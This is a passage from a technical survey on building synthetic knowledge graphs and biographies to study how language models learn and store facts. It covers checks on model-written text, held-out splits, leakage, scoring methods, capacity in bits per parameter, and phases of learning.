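Behnia and colleagues also tested which part of the model was responsible. They took a model trained with low variety, froze everything except its output layer, and retrained that layer on varied data. Accuracy barely improved. When they kept the inner layers of a model trained with high variety and retrained only its output layer on low-variety data, it handled new templates perfectly. This fits the evidence from the probes. In both studies, uniform text seems to harm how a model represents facts internally, and later training can't repair the damage if it leaves those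 representations mostly unchanged. Unlike English, though, the strings of three filler tokens have no synonyms or pronouns, so the experiment tests variety in the text around a fact rather than paraphrase.

### When a language model writes the text

A language model can easily produce varied wording, but it may also add details. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama, a language model from Meta, write a second set of biographies. One describes Anya Briar Forger as "a renowned social media strategist" who loves travelling, though neither detail is among her six attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li rejected any biography that left out an attribute, but that check doesn't catch added details.

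The invented passage about Ada has similar problems. It omits Cleo and makes Ada a teacher. It also states that Eli is Ada's grandson, which is true but wasn't among the five facts in the prompt. Each kind of error misleads the researcher in a different way:

- If the text omits a fact, the model seems to have forgotten something it never saw.
- If the text alters a fact, a model that learned the text correctly seems to hallucinate.
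- If the text adds a fact, the model knows something that isn't on the list.

A fact added during text generation can ruin an experiment even if it is true. Suppose a researcher holds out (Ada, grandmother of, Eli) to test whether a model can infer it. If a generated passage states that Ada is Eli's grandmother, the model can recall the answer from training, and its recall will look like reasoning.

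Training data is one source of claims that appear in the text but not in the graph. Agarwal and colleagues used a T5 model to generate the KELM corpus from Wikidata. The model called the wrestler Neff Maiava an actor because it had first trained on Wikipedia sentences, which often give someone's birth, death and occupation together. Giving the model one triple at a time could make such errors more likely, since it had learned from groups of triples. Agarwal and colleagues therefore grouped up to five triples about the same subject whose relations often occurred together in Wikipedia.

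Newer models make fewer mistakes. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with recent ones given only a prompt and a few examples. On graphs of one to seven triples, two language models used as judges found unfaithful content in 12% to 23% of the fine-tuned models' texts and 2% to 10% of the prompted models' texts. Errors increased with graph size. According to one judge, the share of a fine-tuned T5's texts that omitted a triple rose from 3% for graphs of one or two triples to 27% for graphs of four or more.

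A manual check of 110 graphs is less favourable to the newer models. T5's texts were unfaithful in 14 cases, mostly because of garbled names or wrong relations, and 11 omitted a triple. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a prompted model from Nvidia, omitted a triple only once and contradicted none, but in 9 texts it added plausible details that the graph didn't contain. One automatic judge caught all ten of T5's garbled names and wrong relations, and the other caught eight. Together they flagged only one of the twelve texts with added details, so automatic judges are most likely to miss the error that newer models still make.

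The best-known manual check of this kind was done on text from EntiGraph, a method that starts from documents instead of a graph. A language model lists the entities in a document, then writes about how pairs and triplets of them are related. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes using this method with GPT-4 to expand a collection of 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that the researchers labelled 150 random sentences from the result by hand and judged 53.2% to be subjective. The source document supported 94.4% of the rest (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%).

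Those figures are good enough for EntiGraph's purpose of teaching a model the content of a small collection. Yang doesn't consider subjective sentences a flaw, because interpretation is part of understanding a text. But the figures would be a serious problem for a controlled study. The sample contained only about 70 objective sentences, of which about four were unsupported. If a sentence averages 30 tokens, the full corpus would have roughly 400,000 unsupported sentences, and nobody knows which ones they are. Yang also expects more errors with harder material, such as research papers.

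The EntiGraph check doesn't measure omissions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, sampled facts from Wikipedia articles and checked how many appeared in synthetic text that language models had written from the same articles. With two existing methods that give the model a whole passage to work from, the text included 73% of the facts (WRAP) and 77% (Nemotron-CC). For articles with at least 100 facts, WRAP's share fell to 61%. The missing facts were often about minor people and places or came from single rows of tables, and the text sometimes gave only the year of an exact date. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead extracted the facts first and prompted the model with each one, the share rose to 85%.

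### Checking the text against the triples

A researcher who wants model-written prose has to compare it with the graph. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, fine-tuned language models to do this. Given a set of triples and a text, their verifier labels each triple as correct, incorrect or omitted, and lists any extra facts in the text. The labels yield two scores:

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

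recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

The passage about Ada states four of the five triples correctly, omits the one about Cleo, and adds two facts (the teaching job and the grandson). Its precision is 4/6, or 67%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. For a controlled study, the labels are more useful than the scores because they show which entries on the list need correcting.

To train the verifiers, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues introduced errors into matched triples and texts, for example by deleting a triple so that the text contained an extra fact. On a test set with errors of this kind, the best verifiers had F1 scores (which combine missed errors and false alarms) of about 97% for omitted and incorrect triples, but only about 82% for extra facts. GPT-5.1, given only a prompt, scored 18% for extra facts. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues explain that a verifier can copy an omitted triple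 from its input, but has to find an extra fact in the text and write the triple itself.

Real errors are harder to find than artificial ones. On a sample from KELM, about 69% of the errors that the best verifier reported were genuine, and it found about 74% of the errors that human annotators confirmed or added. People also have trouble identifying added information. When annotators marked whether restaurant descriptions contained any, their agreement was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

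No single check is enough, but a researcher can combine several:

1. Search each text for the names and values in its triples, and have the model rewrite any text that lacks one.
2. Run a verifier to find altered facts and the more obvious additions.
3. Search the whole corpus for passages that mention both entities of a held-out fact, such as Ada and Eli, and read them.
4. Have people read a random sample to estimate how many additions remain.

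Even then, the list of what the model has seen is only approximately complete. Templates need far less checking. The invented biographies use about 300, which one person could read in an afternoon, and templates alone reached 96.6%. For an experiment that depends on knowing exactly what was in the training text, many templates in varied order are usually better than model-written prose.

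## Controlling exposure and scoring the answers

Once the text matches the graph, a researcher has to choose which facts to leave out of training, how often to show the rest, and what counts as a correct answer. If a model answers half of the questions about held-out facts correctly, it may have inferred the answers, guessed them, or recalled them from text that should not have contained them, depending on those choices.

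### What to hold out

Kassner and colleagues split their data by fact. For each rule they tested, a program wrote a list of premises and a list of conclusions. In the family graph, (Ben, married to, Dina) would be a premise and (Dina, married to, Ben) a conclusion. The training text included all the premises and a random 90% of the conclusions, and the test used the other 10%. The model therefore trained on many examples of the rule and on the premises of every test fact.

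If the data is split by fact, the researcher can ensure that the model has already seen every entity in the test. Wang, Tan and colleagues require this because reasoning cannot help with an entity whose random number the model has never seen.

Hron and colleagues instead split the facts by subject, keeping each subject's facts together. A model tested on a held-out subject can therefore use only the subject's name, any mentions of it as the object of other facts, and what is common in the graph. This split is good for measuring how well a model guesses, but it is a poor test of whether the model can combine facts.

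Allen-Zhu and Li split the data by person, but they held out only questions. Every biography was in the training text, so a wrong answer means the model failed to use a fact it had seen hundreds of times.

Zhu and colleagues withhold one direction of each link in some of their graphs. Each training graph has seven facts about three people: a kinship link in both directions, a symmetric link in both directions, and three jobs. The model also trains on 500 evaluation graphs, which have five facts each because they keep only one direction of each link. It might read that Ben is the father of Eli, but never that Eli is the son of Ben, and then have to answer "Who is the son of Ben?". The fine-tuning questions come only from the training graphs. A third group of people appears only in test prompts, which state one direction of a link and ask for the other, so the model doesn't have to remember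 anything about them.

| Study | What the model trains on | What the test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Kassner and colleagues | all premises, 90% of conclusions | the other conclusions |
| Hron and colleagues | all facts about most subjects | facts about the other subjects |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | all biographies, questions about half of the people | answers about the other half |
| Zhu and colleagues | both directions of each link in most graphs, one direction in 500 | the missing direction |

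Searching the finished text for the withheld direction is worthwhile. An example evaluation paragraph in Zhu and colleagues' paper has all seven sentences, including the two that should be missing. This is probably an error in the example, because their formula for the evaluation text lists only five. Their models also did much worse when a question reversed the order of the names, which would be surprising if they had trained on both orders. But if the real corpus had the same error, the test would measure recall instead of inference.

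Withholding a combination is similar. The text includes both links but never the fact that follows from them. Wang, Yue and colleagues were stricter with the atomic facts they set aside in their random graph. They left those facts out of every combination in the training text, so a model had no practice using them as part of a chain.

### Three levels of visibility

Hron and colleagues needed more than a training set and a test set because they trained two kinds of model. The first learned the triples. The second, a detector, judged whether the first model's answers were hallucinations. A detector that had trained on a fact might have memorised the right answer, and it would then look good at spotting errors without being any use on other facts. They therefore divided the subjects into three sets:

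| Set | Language model trains on it | Detector trains on it | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | yes | yes, except at full size | 6,505,590 (1% sample), 65,150,414 (10%), 555,969,021 (full) |
| Partially visible | yes | no | 159,502 (10%), 1,606,058 (full) |
| Invisible | no | no | 19,311 |

The unusual set is the partially visible one, which allows a fair test of a detector on facts that the language model had every chance to learn. Even at full size, it adds only 0.3% to the model's training data. The invisible set shows how often the model is right about subjects it has never trained on.

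To train the detectors, Hron and colleagues had each language model answer every question in its training set five times. They used 90% of the data for training, 5% for choosing settings and 5% for testing. The test is only valid if all five answers to a question are in the same part of the split. Otherwise the detector could learn in training that "Rome" is wrong for Conti's birthplace and then be tested on the same answer.

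### Counting exposures

In the corpus of Hron and colleagues, each triple appears exactly once per pass, or epoch, so the number of passes is the number of exposures. They trained for 1 to 200 passes on the 1% sample, up to 20 on the 10% sample and up to 2 on the full graph. The longest run at each size took 520,000 training steps. With a fixed amount of computing, showing a model more facts means showing each one fewer times.

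Extra passes also mean more training overall, so it is hard to tell whether repeating a fact helped or the model got better in general. Kassner and colleagues avoided this problem in their frequency experiment by putting facts with 1 to 100 copies in the same corpus, with 8,000 facts at each level, so that all the facts shared one model and one training run.

The number of exposures is also easy to confuse with the number of wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li separated the two by fixing the length of training. Each run had 80,000 steps of 96 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 3.9 billion tokens. With one biography of about 73 tokens per person, the corpus has 7.3 million tokens, and the model is trained on it about 540 times. With five biographies per person, the corpus is five times as long, so the model is trained on each biography about 108 times but still sees each fact about 540 times. The rise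 in accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6% therefore can't be due to more exposures.

In the run that mixed questions into the original training, questions made up 80% of the tokens, so the model read each biography only about 108 times. It still correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about people who had not appeared in any of its training questions.

Exposures are harder to compare in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. They wrote ten paragraphs about each graph in their main runs, and for each corpus size they chose the number of passes that gave the best accuracy. They used about 2,000 passes for 2,000 training graphs, 460 for 50,000 and 1,000 for 100,000, so each fact had about 20,000, 4,600 and 10,000 exposures. The number of evaluation graphs stayed at 500, so their share of all graphs fell from 20% in the smallest of these corpora to 0.5% in the largest. A change in accuracy between two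 sizes could reflect the number of facts, the number of exposures, or the evaluation graphs' share of the corpus.

### How held-out facts leak

A held-out fact can reach the model even if no training sentence states it. Splitting by subject prevents one kind of leak, since a person's date of birth and age are always in the same set, but it doesn't prevent leaks between subjects. If Ada is in the training set and Ben is held out, the model trains on (Ada, mother of, Ben), and the test may ask whose child Ben is. The reversed triples in FB15K caused the same problem.

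Such leaks are easy to find in a generated graph, because the researcher can apply the graph's rules to the training set and see which held-out facts follow. The researcher must remove those facts from a test of recall or guessing, and keep only those facts in a test of inference. Nobody has all the rules for a real graph, so a researcher can remove obvious pairs, such as age and date of birth, but can't be sure of having found the rest.

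Questions with several right answers cause a different problem. Suppose an album has ten tracks, and a random split puts six in the training set and four in the test set. Both sets then contain the question "Which tracks are on this album?", but with different answer keys. Scoring against the test key would mark any of the six tracks wrong, and scoring against the training key would count any of the four as a hallucination. Hron and colleagues therefore keep all the objects for a given subject and relation in the same set.

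### When two people share a name

Names can leak too. If a program draws names at random and doesn't check for repeats, someone in the test set may have the same name as someone in the training set. With a pool of M equally likely names, a single draw misses a particular name with probability 1 − 1/M. After n draws, the probability that at least one of them has hit it is

1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/M)

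If 400,000 names are drawn at random from a pool of one million, the chance that any given name has been drawn at least once is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. About a third of the people in a new test set would therefore have names the model had seen in training.

Zhu and colleagues draw from a pool of this size. Every graph needs three names, and their largest corpus has 200,000 training graphs. They state that the people in their three types of graph don't overlap because the names are "sampled independently". But independent draws from the same pool can overlap, and with this many draws they almost certainly will. They describe no check for repeated names. Unless their code has one, the expected overlap is as follows:

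| Training graphs | Names drawn | Chance that a test name is already in use | Evaluation graphs with at least one such name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3% | 9% |
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 14% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 26% | 59% |
| 200,000 | 600,000 | 45% | 83% |

Overlap like this would merge two people into one, but it would rarely reveal a held-out answer, because the program draws the links in each graph independently. At the largest size, 45% of the people in the evaluation graphs would also have a job in some training graph, nearly always a different one. A question about their job would then have at least two right answers, but the key lists only one. Questions about kinship would be affected less often. For example, "Who is the son of Ben?" has a second answer only if another Ben is the father in a training graph, which would happen about 6%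 of the time.

So the overlap would lower scores on the largest corpora, but only slightly compared with the changes that Zhu and colleagues report. Accuracy on the withheld direction falls below 5% at 200,000 graphs, which a few percent of ambiguous questions can't explain. Their main positive finding, that models can apply a relation's logic to new people, already appears with 10,000 graphs, where about 3% of the names would be familiar. The overlap casts doubt only on the description of the test people as unseen at the largest sizes.

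The biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li generated don't have this problem, since the program draws again whenever a full name is taken. With 100,000 people the check hardly matters, because the pool has 160 million names and only about 31 pairs of people would share one without it. It matters more in their later work with 20 million people, where about 12% of new names would otherwise be repeats. Researchers with a smaller pool can also guarantee unique names by shuffling the list of possible names and assigning them in order. A million names would have been enough for all the graphs in the largest corpus of Zhu and colleagues.

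### Scoring a ranked list

The right scoring method depends on how the model answers and how many answers are correct. Models such as BERT, which fill in a blank, assign a probability to every candidate, so a researcher can rank them. Kassner and colleagues score the ranking with precision at m, where m is the number of correct objects for the question:

precision at m = (correct objects among the top m) / m

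They average this over all questions. Ada is the mother of Ben and Cleo, so m is 2. If the model ranks Ben first, Eli second and Cleo third, its score is 1/2. The method is fair to questions with several answers because it never requires more objects than exist. But if Ben was in the training text and only Cleo was held out, the model scores 1/2 here without inferring anything, unless the researcher first removes the training answers from the ranking.

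Precision at m also tests only true facts. Kassner and colleagues found that a model that treats every relation as symmetric scores perfectly on the symmetric ones, so a test of a rule also needs relations that don't follow it.

### Multiple choice

Wang, Tan and colleagues use multiple choice, so that the model doesn't have to produce an entity's number in the correct form. For each of 1,000 held-out triples (h, r, t), they add nine random wrong entities to the right one and score the model's choice:

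answer = the option e with the largest P(e | h, r)

accuracy = (number of answers equal to t) / 1,000

Each question has ten options, only one of which is correct. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Blind guessing gives 10%, but a model can do far better without knowing the fact. If the question is where Ada was born and nine of the options are people, it only has to know that people are born in places. Suppose the model has learned that the answer belongs to a certain fraction f of all entities, and picks at random among the options that qualify. Its expected accuracy is

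(1 − (1 − f)¹⁰) / (10f)

This comes to 65% if a tenth of the entities qualify and 91% if a fiftieth do. This matters for graphs grown under rules that allow each type of entity only certain links. One remedy is to draw the wrong options from entities that already occur as objects of the same relation.

Wang, Tan and colleagues also report the loss, the average of −log P(t | h, r), which reveals this kind of partial knowledge. In a graph of 10,000 entities, a model that knows only that the answer is one of 1,000 gets 65% of the multiple-choice questions right, but its loss is log 1,000, or about 6.9. A model that knew nothing would have a loss of 9.2, and one that was certain of the right answer would have a loss of 0. However, even a perfect model can't reach 0 on questions with several right answers. If Ada has two children and the model gives each a probability of one half, its loss is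 about 0.7.

### Exact match after training on questions

After fine-tuning a model on questions about half of the people, Allen-Zhu and Li ask it about the others and count the answers that match the correct string exactly:

accuracy = (answers identical to the key) / (questions asked)

Synonyms and partial answers count as wrong, so "Meta" is wrong if the biography uses "Meta Platforms". This works because each employer has only one name in the corpus, though it would be harsh for ordinary text.

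The score depends partly on the fine-tuning settings and on how answers are drawn from the model. Allen-Zhu and Li tried several fine-tuning settings and reported the best test accuracy. This makes their failures more convincing, because none of the settings worked, but it may slightly overstate their successes. They used the model's most probable answer. Zhu and colleagues drew answers at random according to the model's probabilities, slightly sharpened, so a model that gives the right answer the highest probability will still sometimes be marked wrong. The number of practice questions seems to matter less. In a run with 2,000 training graphs, Zhu and colleagues found that 20% of the available questions were enough for high accuracy, while 10% gave only modest results.

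A shortcut is to check only the first token of the answer, which is faster but much easier to guess. For the biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, a model that always gives the most common answer would score roughly as follows:

| Attribute | Whole answer | First token only |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.001% | 8.3% |
| Birth city | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| University | 0.3% | 37.0% |
| Field of study | 1% | 4.0% |
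| Employer | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Work city | 13.7% | 14.8% |

So many universities have names beginning with "University" that a first-token score of 37% shows no knowledge of where anyone studied.

### Precision and recall over repeated answers

For questions with several answers, Hron and colleagues ask a model the same question 16 times. If O is the set of objects that the training set lists for the question, then

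precision = (answers that are in O) / 16

recall = (different members of O given at least once) / (size of O)

The hallucination rate is 1 minus the precision. They average both scores over all questions and repeat the test at six temperatures from 0 to 1. The temperature T controls how much the answers vary. It changes each probability p to p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the model uses its original probabilities. As T falls, the most likely answers become more likely, and at T = 0 the model always gives its top answer.

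Take an album with five tracks. Suppose a model gives their titles probabilities of 40%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the remaining 10% goes to a title that isn't on the album. For simplicity, each title is a single token. A track with probability p turns up at least once in 16 answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, and the expected recall is the average of this over the five tracks:

| Temperature | Hallucination rate | Different correct tracks, on average | Recall |
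|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.3 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3.4 | 67% |
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 20% |

Lowering the temperature removes the hallucinations, but the model hasn't learned anything, since its weights are the same in all three rows. At temperature 0, it gives the same correct answer 16 times and never mentions the other four tracks. If its most likely answer had been a wrong title, its hallucination rate would have been 100%. Hron and colleagues warn against judging a model by its hallucination rate alone, since a model can lower it just by making fewer claims.

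The number of samples also limits recall. Hron and colleagues keep questions with up to 20 correct objects. When a question has 20, the 16 sampled answers can cover at most 80% of them, even if the model knows them all.

### Allowing for guesses

A researcher can calculate the chance of a lucky guess when a program drew the facts independently. For other graphs, the accuracy on held-out facts can serve as an estimate. Suppose a model recalls a share k of the facts it trained on and guesses the rest with success rate g. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)g, which gives

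k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

A model with 60% accuracy on its training facts and 50% on held-out ones would have recalled only about 20% of the training facts. The correction hardly changes the score for birth cities in bioS, where g is 0.5%.

The estimate assumes that the training facts a model can't recall are as hard to guess as the held-out facts. They may be easier to guess when the data is split by subject. A model that can't recall someone's age but can recall their date of birth can work out the age, and the formula would count that inference as recall. The model can't do this for a held-out person because it has seen neither fact.

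### Exposure without learning

The list of exposures shows which facts a model could have learned, but the number of exposures to a fact can be a poor predictor of whether the model learned it. In one run by Zhu and colleagues, facts about jobs and relationships appeared equally often, but the best accuracy was above 95% on questions about jobs and around 50% on questions about relationships.

A model also learns less from some exposures than from others. In the training graphs of Zhu and colleagues, both directions of a link are in the same paragraph. When the model reaches "Eli is the son of Ben", it may already have read that Ben is Eli's father, so it can predict the sentence from the earlier one without storing anything about Eli. Zhu and colleagues saw this risk when they trained a different kind of model, which fills in gaps using the text on both sides. For that model, they used whole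 paragraphs for only a quarter of the training data, single sentences for another quarter, and random selections from a paragraph for the remaining half. The model therefore often had to fill a gap without seeing the matching sentence.

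## Memorising facts: frequency, capacity and the course of learning

In 2020, Kassner and colleagues ran an early test of how well a model memorises atomic facts. They cut BERT down to a single layer and trained it on 800,000 random facts, to imitate on a small scale a model trained on more than it can store. Each fact appeared in the text between 1 and 100 times. The model correctly recalled almost none of the facts that appeared fewer than 15 times, and about 80% of those that appeared 100 times.

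A program had drawn all the facts at random, so those with 100 copies differed from the others only in how often they appeared. Natural text doesn't allow such a clean comparison. Gottesman and colleagues followed learning on their annotated corpus and found that a fact's frequency alone didn't determine whether a model learned or forgot it. They suspect that the timing of the fact's first appearance and the names the text uses for its entities also matter.

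In another experiment, Kassner and colleagues' one-layer model learned most facts that appeared in the text only once, so fifteen copies isn't a general threshold. The program put entities into groups of 250 and, for some relations, gave each group ten typical attributes, much as primates typically eat fruit. Each member received about half of the ten. The text also included exceptions, whose attributes were drawn from the full list of 2,250. The model memorised all the typical facts but only about 80% of the exceptions. When Kassner and colleagues added ten copies of each exception instead of one, the model learned every exception, but its accuracy on the typical facts fell to about 90% because the two kinds of fact were competing for the model's limited capacity.

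The exceptions may have been harder because each one contains more information. Once a model has learned a group's members and its ten attributes, it needs 10 bits to record which of the ten a member has, or 2 bits for each of about five facts. An exception takes about 11 bits, because it could be any of 2,250 attributes. Kassner and colleagues suggest that a model needn't memorise facts that fit a pattern, since it can fill them in. That can't fully explain the difference here, because the pattern doesn't show which half of the ten attributes a member has.

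### Counting the bits a model has stored

Kassner and colleagues didn't vary the size of their model, so their results don't show how much a larger one could hold. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), using their invented biographies. They knew in advance how many bits there were to learn, and a model's loss shows how many of those bits it is still missing:

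bits stored = N × (log₂ N₀ − L_name) + N × (log₂ S₀ − L_value)

Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, so log₂ S₀ is the 47.6 bits in one biography. L_name and L_value are the model's losses on a person's name and on all their attributes. Each loss is summed over the relevant tokens, averaged over people and expressed in bits.

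If a model gives all 263 employers the same probability, its loss on the employer is 8.04 bits and it has stored nothing about the employer. If it gives the right employer a probability of one half, its loss is 1 bit and it has stored 7.04 bits. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so its loss on names is log₂ N. It has therefore stored log₂(N₀ / N) bits per name, which matches the earlier count of the information in the graph.

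The sums leave out the rest of each sentence because a model also gets better at predicting stock phrases such as "She spent her early years in", and an average over all tokens would mix that skill with what it has learned about people.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, the weights must hold at least this much information. Their proof averages over randomly drawn populations. It couldn't work for one fixed set of facts, because a designer could build those facts into the model's architecture and need no weights. The method doesn't apply to web text either, because nobody can count the bits in its facts.

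They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, nearly always in a new combination of sentences, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Deep, narrow models stored about as much as shallow, wide ones. In bioD, their more artificial dataset, peak capacity stayed above 2 bits per parameter when they varied the number of attributes, the length of the values and the size of the vocabulary. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the finished weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

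As in the earlier experiments, models trained on a single fixed biography per person could answer almost no questions, even though they stored slightly less than 2 bits per parameter. Models trained on varied biographies could answer questions about nearly everything they had stored. The exception was models filled to capacity, which answered somewhat fewer questions than their stored facts would allow.

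Another measurement gives a figure of the same order. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), models trained on random sequences of tokens stored 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, and higher numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Reproducing a random string is a different task from finding an attribute by a person's name, so the two figures needn't agree. For real facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata in 100 passes would take about 1,000 billion parameters. That estimate counts facts, whose information content is unknown, so it can't be converted into bits per parameter.

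Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. They extrapolate from models less than a tenth of that size, trained only on biographies, with 1,000 exposures to each fact.

### A model for ten million people

The same results give a rule for choosing a model's size. Every model that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned its biographies almost perfectly after 1,000 exposures. For 10 million people, the calculation is:

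1. Each name takes log₂(160 million / 10 million) = 4 bits.
2. With 47.6 bits of attributes, each person takes 51.6 bits.
3. Ten million people take 516 million bits, or about 65 megabytes.
4. At 1.8 bits per parameter, the model needs about 287 million parameters.

For this population, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 20 layers and about 255 million parameters, which put it at the limit of 2 bits per parameter. Training on nearly 800 billion tokens took 8.5 days on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. With only 100 exposures, training would take a tenth as long, but the model would need at least 500 million parameters to store the same facts.

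The calculation also rules out lack of capacity as the reason for an earlier failure, in which a model could answer only 9.7% of questions about people whose biographies it had memorised. That model had 124 million parameters, or 88 million without the unused part of its vocabulary. The 100,000 biographies contained about 5.8 million bits, less than 0.1 bits per parameter, so the problem was how the model had stored the facts.

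### When most of the text is useless

Web text contains many details that appear once and never again, such as the serial number of a random product. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took only an eighth of the tokens from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The other seven eighths came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared even once during training. They then measured what the model had stored about the first group:

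| Other seven eighths of the text | Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100% (baseline) |
| 100 million people | 100 | 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | 33% |
| 100 million people | 600 | 67% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 77% |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 100 | 50% |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 300 | 100% |

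The useful facts appeared 100 times in both the first and second rows, yet the model stored 20 times less in the second. Even 1,000 exposures, which took 80 times as much training as the baseline, didn't make up the difference. Constantly repeating the same 1,000 people did no harm.

In the last two rows, every useful biography began with a special token. The model was never given the token's meaning, but it learned to prioritise the text that followed. This suggests that the main problem was telling the two groups apart, since a biography of someone who will appear 100 times looks just like one of someone who won't appear again. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each web page in a training set. Nobody could have measured these losses on ordinary web text, because they would have had to sort every fact into useful or useless and count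 how often each one appeared.

### Which designs learn facts faster

Most current language models are Transformers, which alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. With 1,000 exposures, models without feed-forward layers also reached about 2 bits per parameter, although researchers often describe those layers as the place where facts are stored. Differences between designs appeared at 100 exposures, when removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5 and models built like Meta's LLaMA stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li changed LLaMA towards GPT-2 one part at a time and traced its lower capacity to its gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two signals together and take longer to train.

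Allen-Zhu therefore used 100 exposures to compare more designs on 50,000 to 2 million biographies in a 2025 paper from the same series, *Architecture Design and the Magic of Canon Layers*. A Canon layer mixes each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it. Adding these layers raised the capacity of a LLaMA-style model by 10% to 15%, recovering about half of what it had lost from using gated layers, but did not raise GPT-2's capacity.

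Linear models such as Mamba2 compress the preceding text into a summary of fixed size instead of looking back at each token, as Transformers do. When every model had Canon layers, the linear models stored about 40% more factual knowledge than the Transformers, but the Transformers could follow chains of links two to four times as long.

The results for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward layers, are less consistent. In the 2024 study, models with 32 experts stored less per parameter than ordinary models by a factor of 1.5 at 100 exposures. Allen-Zhu's later paper reports a loss of up to a factor of ten. The earlier figure compares only the highest storage per parameter that any model of each kind reached, which may explain part of the difference.

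All these comparisons measure how fast a design learns, since most of the differences disappear with longer training. They would be hard to make on web text. When Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of it, changing only the random seed moved some benchmark scores by 4 to 9 percentage points. The biography test is also easy for others to repeat, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses it on models that run the same layers several times.

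### Three phases of learning

Capacity measurements describe a model at the end of training. Zucchet and colleagues wanted to measure recall throughout training, so they changed the biographies to make this possible. Every sentence gives the person's full name and the type of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". The model's loss on "Shanghai" then measures recall directly, without fine-tuning on questions. For each person, they used 20 of the 25 templates per attribute in training and kept five for testing, so the model couldn't do well just by reciting a training sentence.

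They also calculated the loss of an ideal model that has learned how common each value is but nothing about individuals. With 800 cities, 500 companies and so on, this loss is about 6.8 per attribute. A model can only achieve a lower loss by learning about particular people. No such baseline exists for natural text, where an unknown share of the facts can be guessed from others.

Their standard model had 44 million parameters and trained on 64,000 people for 16,000 steps, which works out at about 32 biographies per person. Its learning went through three phases:

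1. It quickly learned which values occur for each attribute, and its loss fell to the baseline.
2. The loss then stayed there. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. The loss fell again as the model learned who was born where and who worked for whom.

The pattern was the same for models of up to 400 million parameters, at various learning rates, and in a model with recurrent layers instead of attention. Behnia and colleagues saw similar stages with their strings of filler tokens, in which the model first learned where a fact belongs and then learned the fact itself.

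The model changes during the plateau even though the loss hardly moves. Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a model at different points in its training, then trained new models from the same starting weights, each using the attention patterns of one saved copy. A model given attention patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. One given patterns from the first 1,000 steps learned more slowly than with untrained attention, probably because the early copy attended to words like "native" instead of the name.

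Their explanation is that a model can't easily associate Shanghai with James Frida Zhu until it attends to his name when predicting the city. Before that, training spreads the correction for a wrong prediction over irrelevant words. Attention to the name did increase throughout the plateau, which fits this account.

### Some people more often than others

If the plateau is the time a model needs to learn where to look, repeating a few people often might be enough for it to learn this. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the probability of drawing the i-th person proportional to i^(−α). At α = 0, everyone is equally likely, and the distribution becomes more uneven as α increases. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. At α = 0.7 and 64,000 people, the most frequent person would appear about 23,000 times in a standard run and the least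 frequent about 10 times.

The drawback of an uneven distribution is that the model learns rare people slowly in the third phase. An uneven distribution therefore helps most when the plateau would otherwise take up much of the training, because there are many people or few steps. Too much repetition made results worse, probably because the model overfitted to the most frequent people.

A better approach was to change the distribution during training, starting with a subset of the people and then switching to everyone. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way reached 94.9% accuracy. To check that the gain didn't come just from having fewer people to learn, Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on only 83,000 people. It got 97.7% of their attributes right, which is equivalent to 63.3% of the attributes of all 128,000.

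At the usual 16,000 steps, those 83,000 people appeared only about 25 times each, far fewer than the 100 exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li needed to store 1 bit per parameter. But this model had to store only about 0.1 bits per parameter. The number of exposures needed to learn a fact seems to depend heavily on how full the model is, which may also be why the threshold varied so much in Kassner and colleagues' experiments.

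### What new people do to old facts

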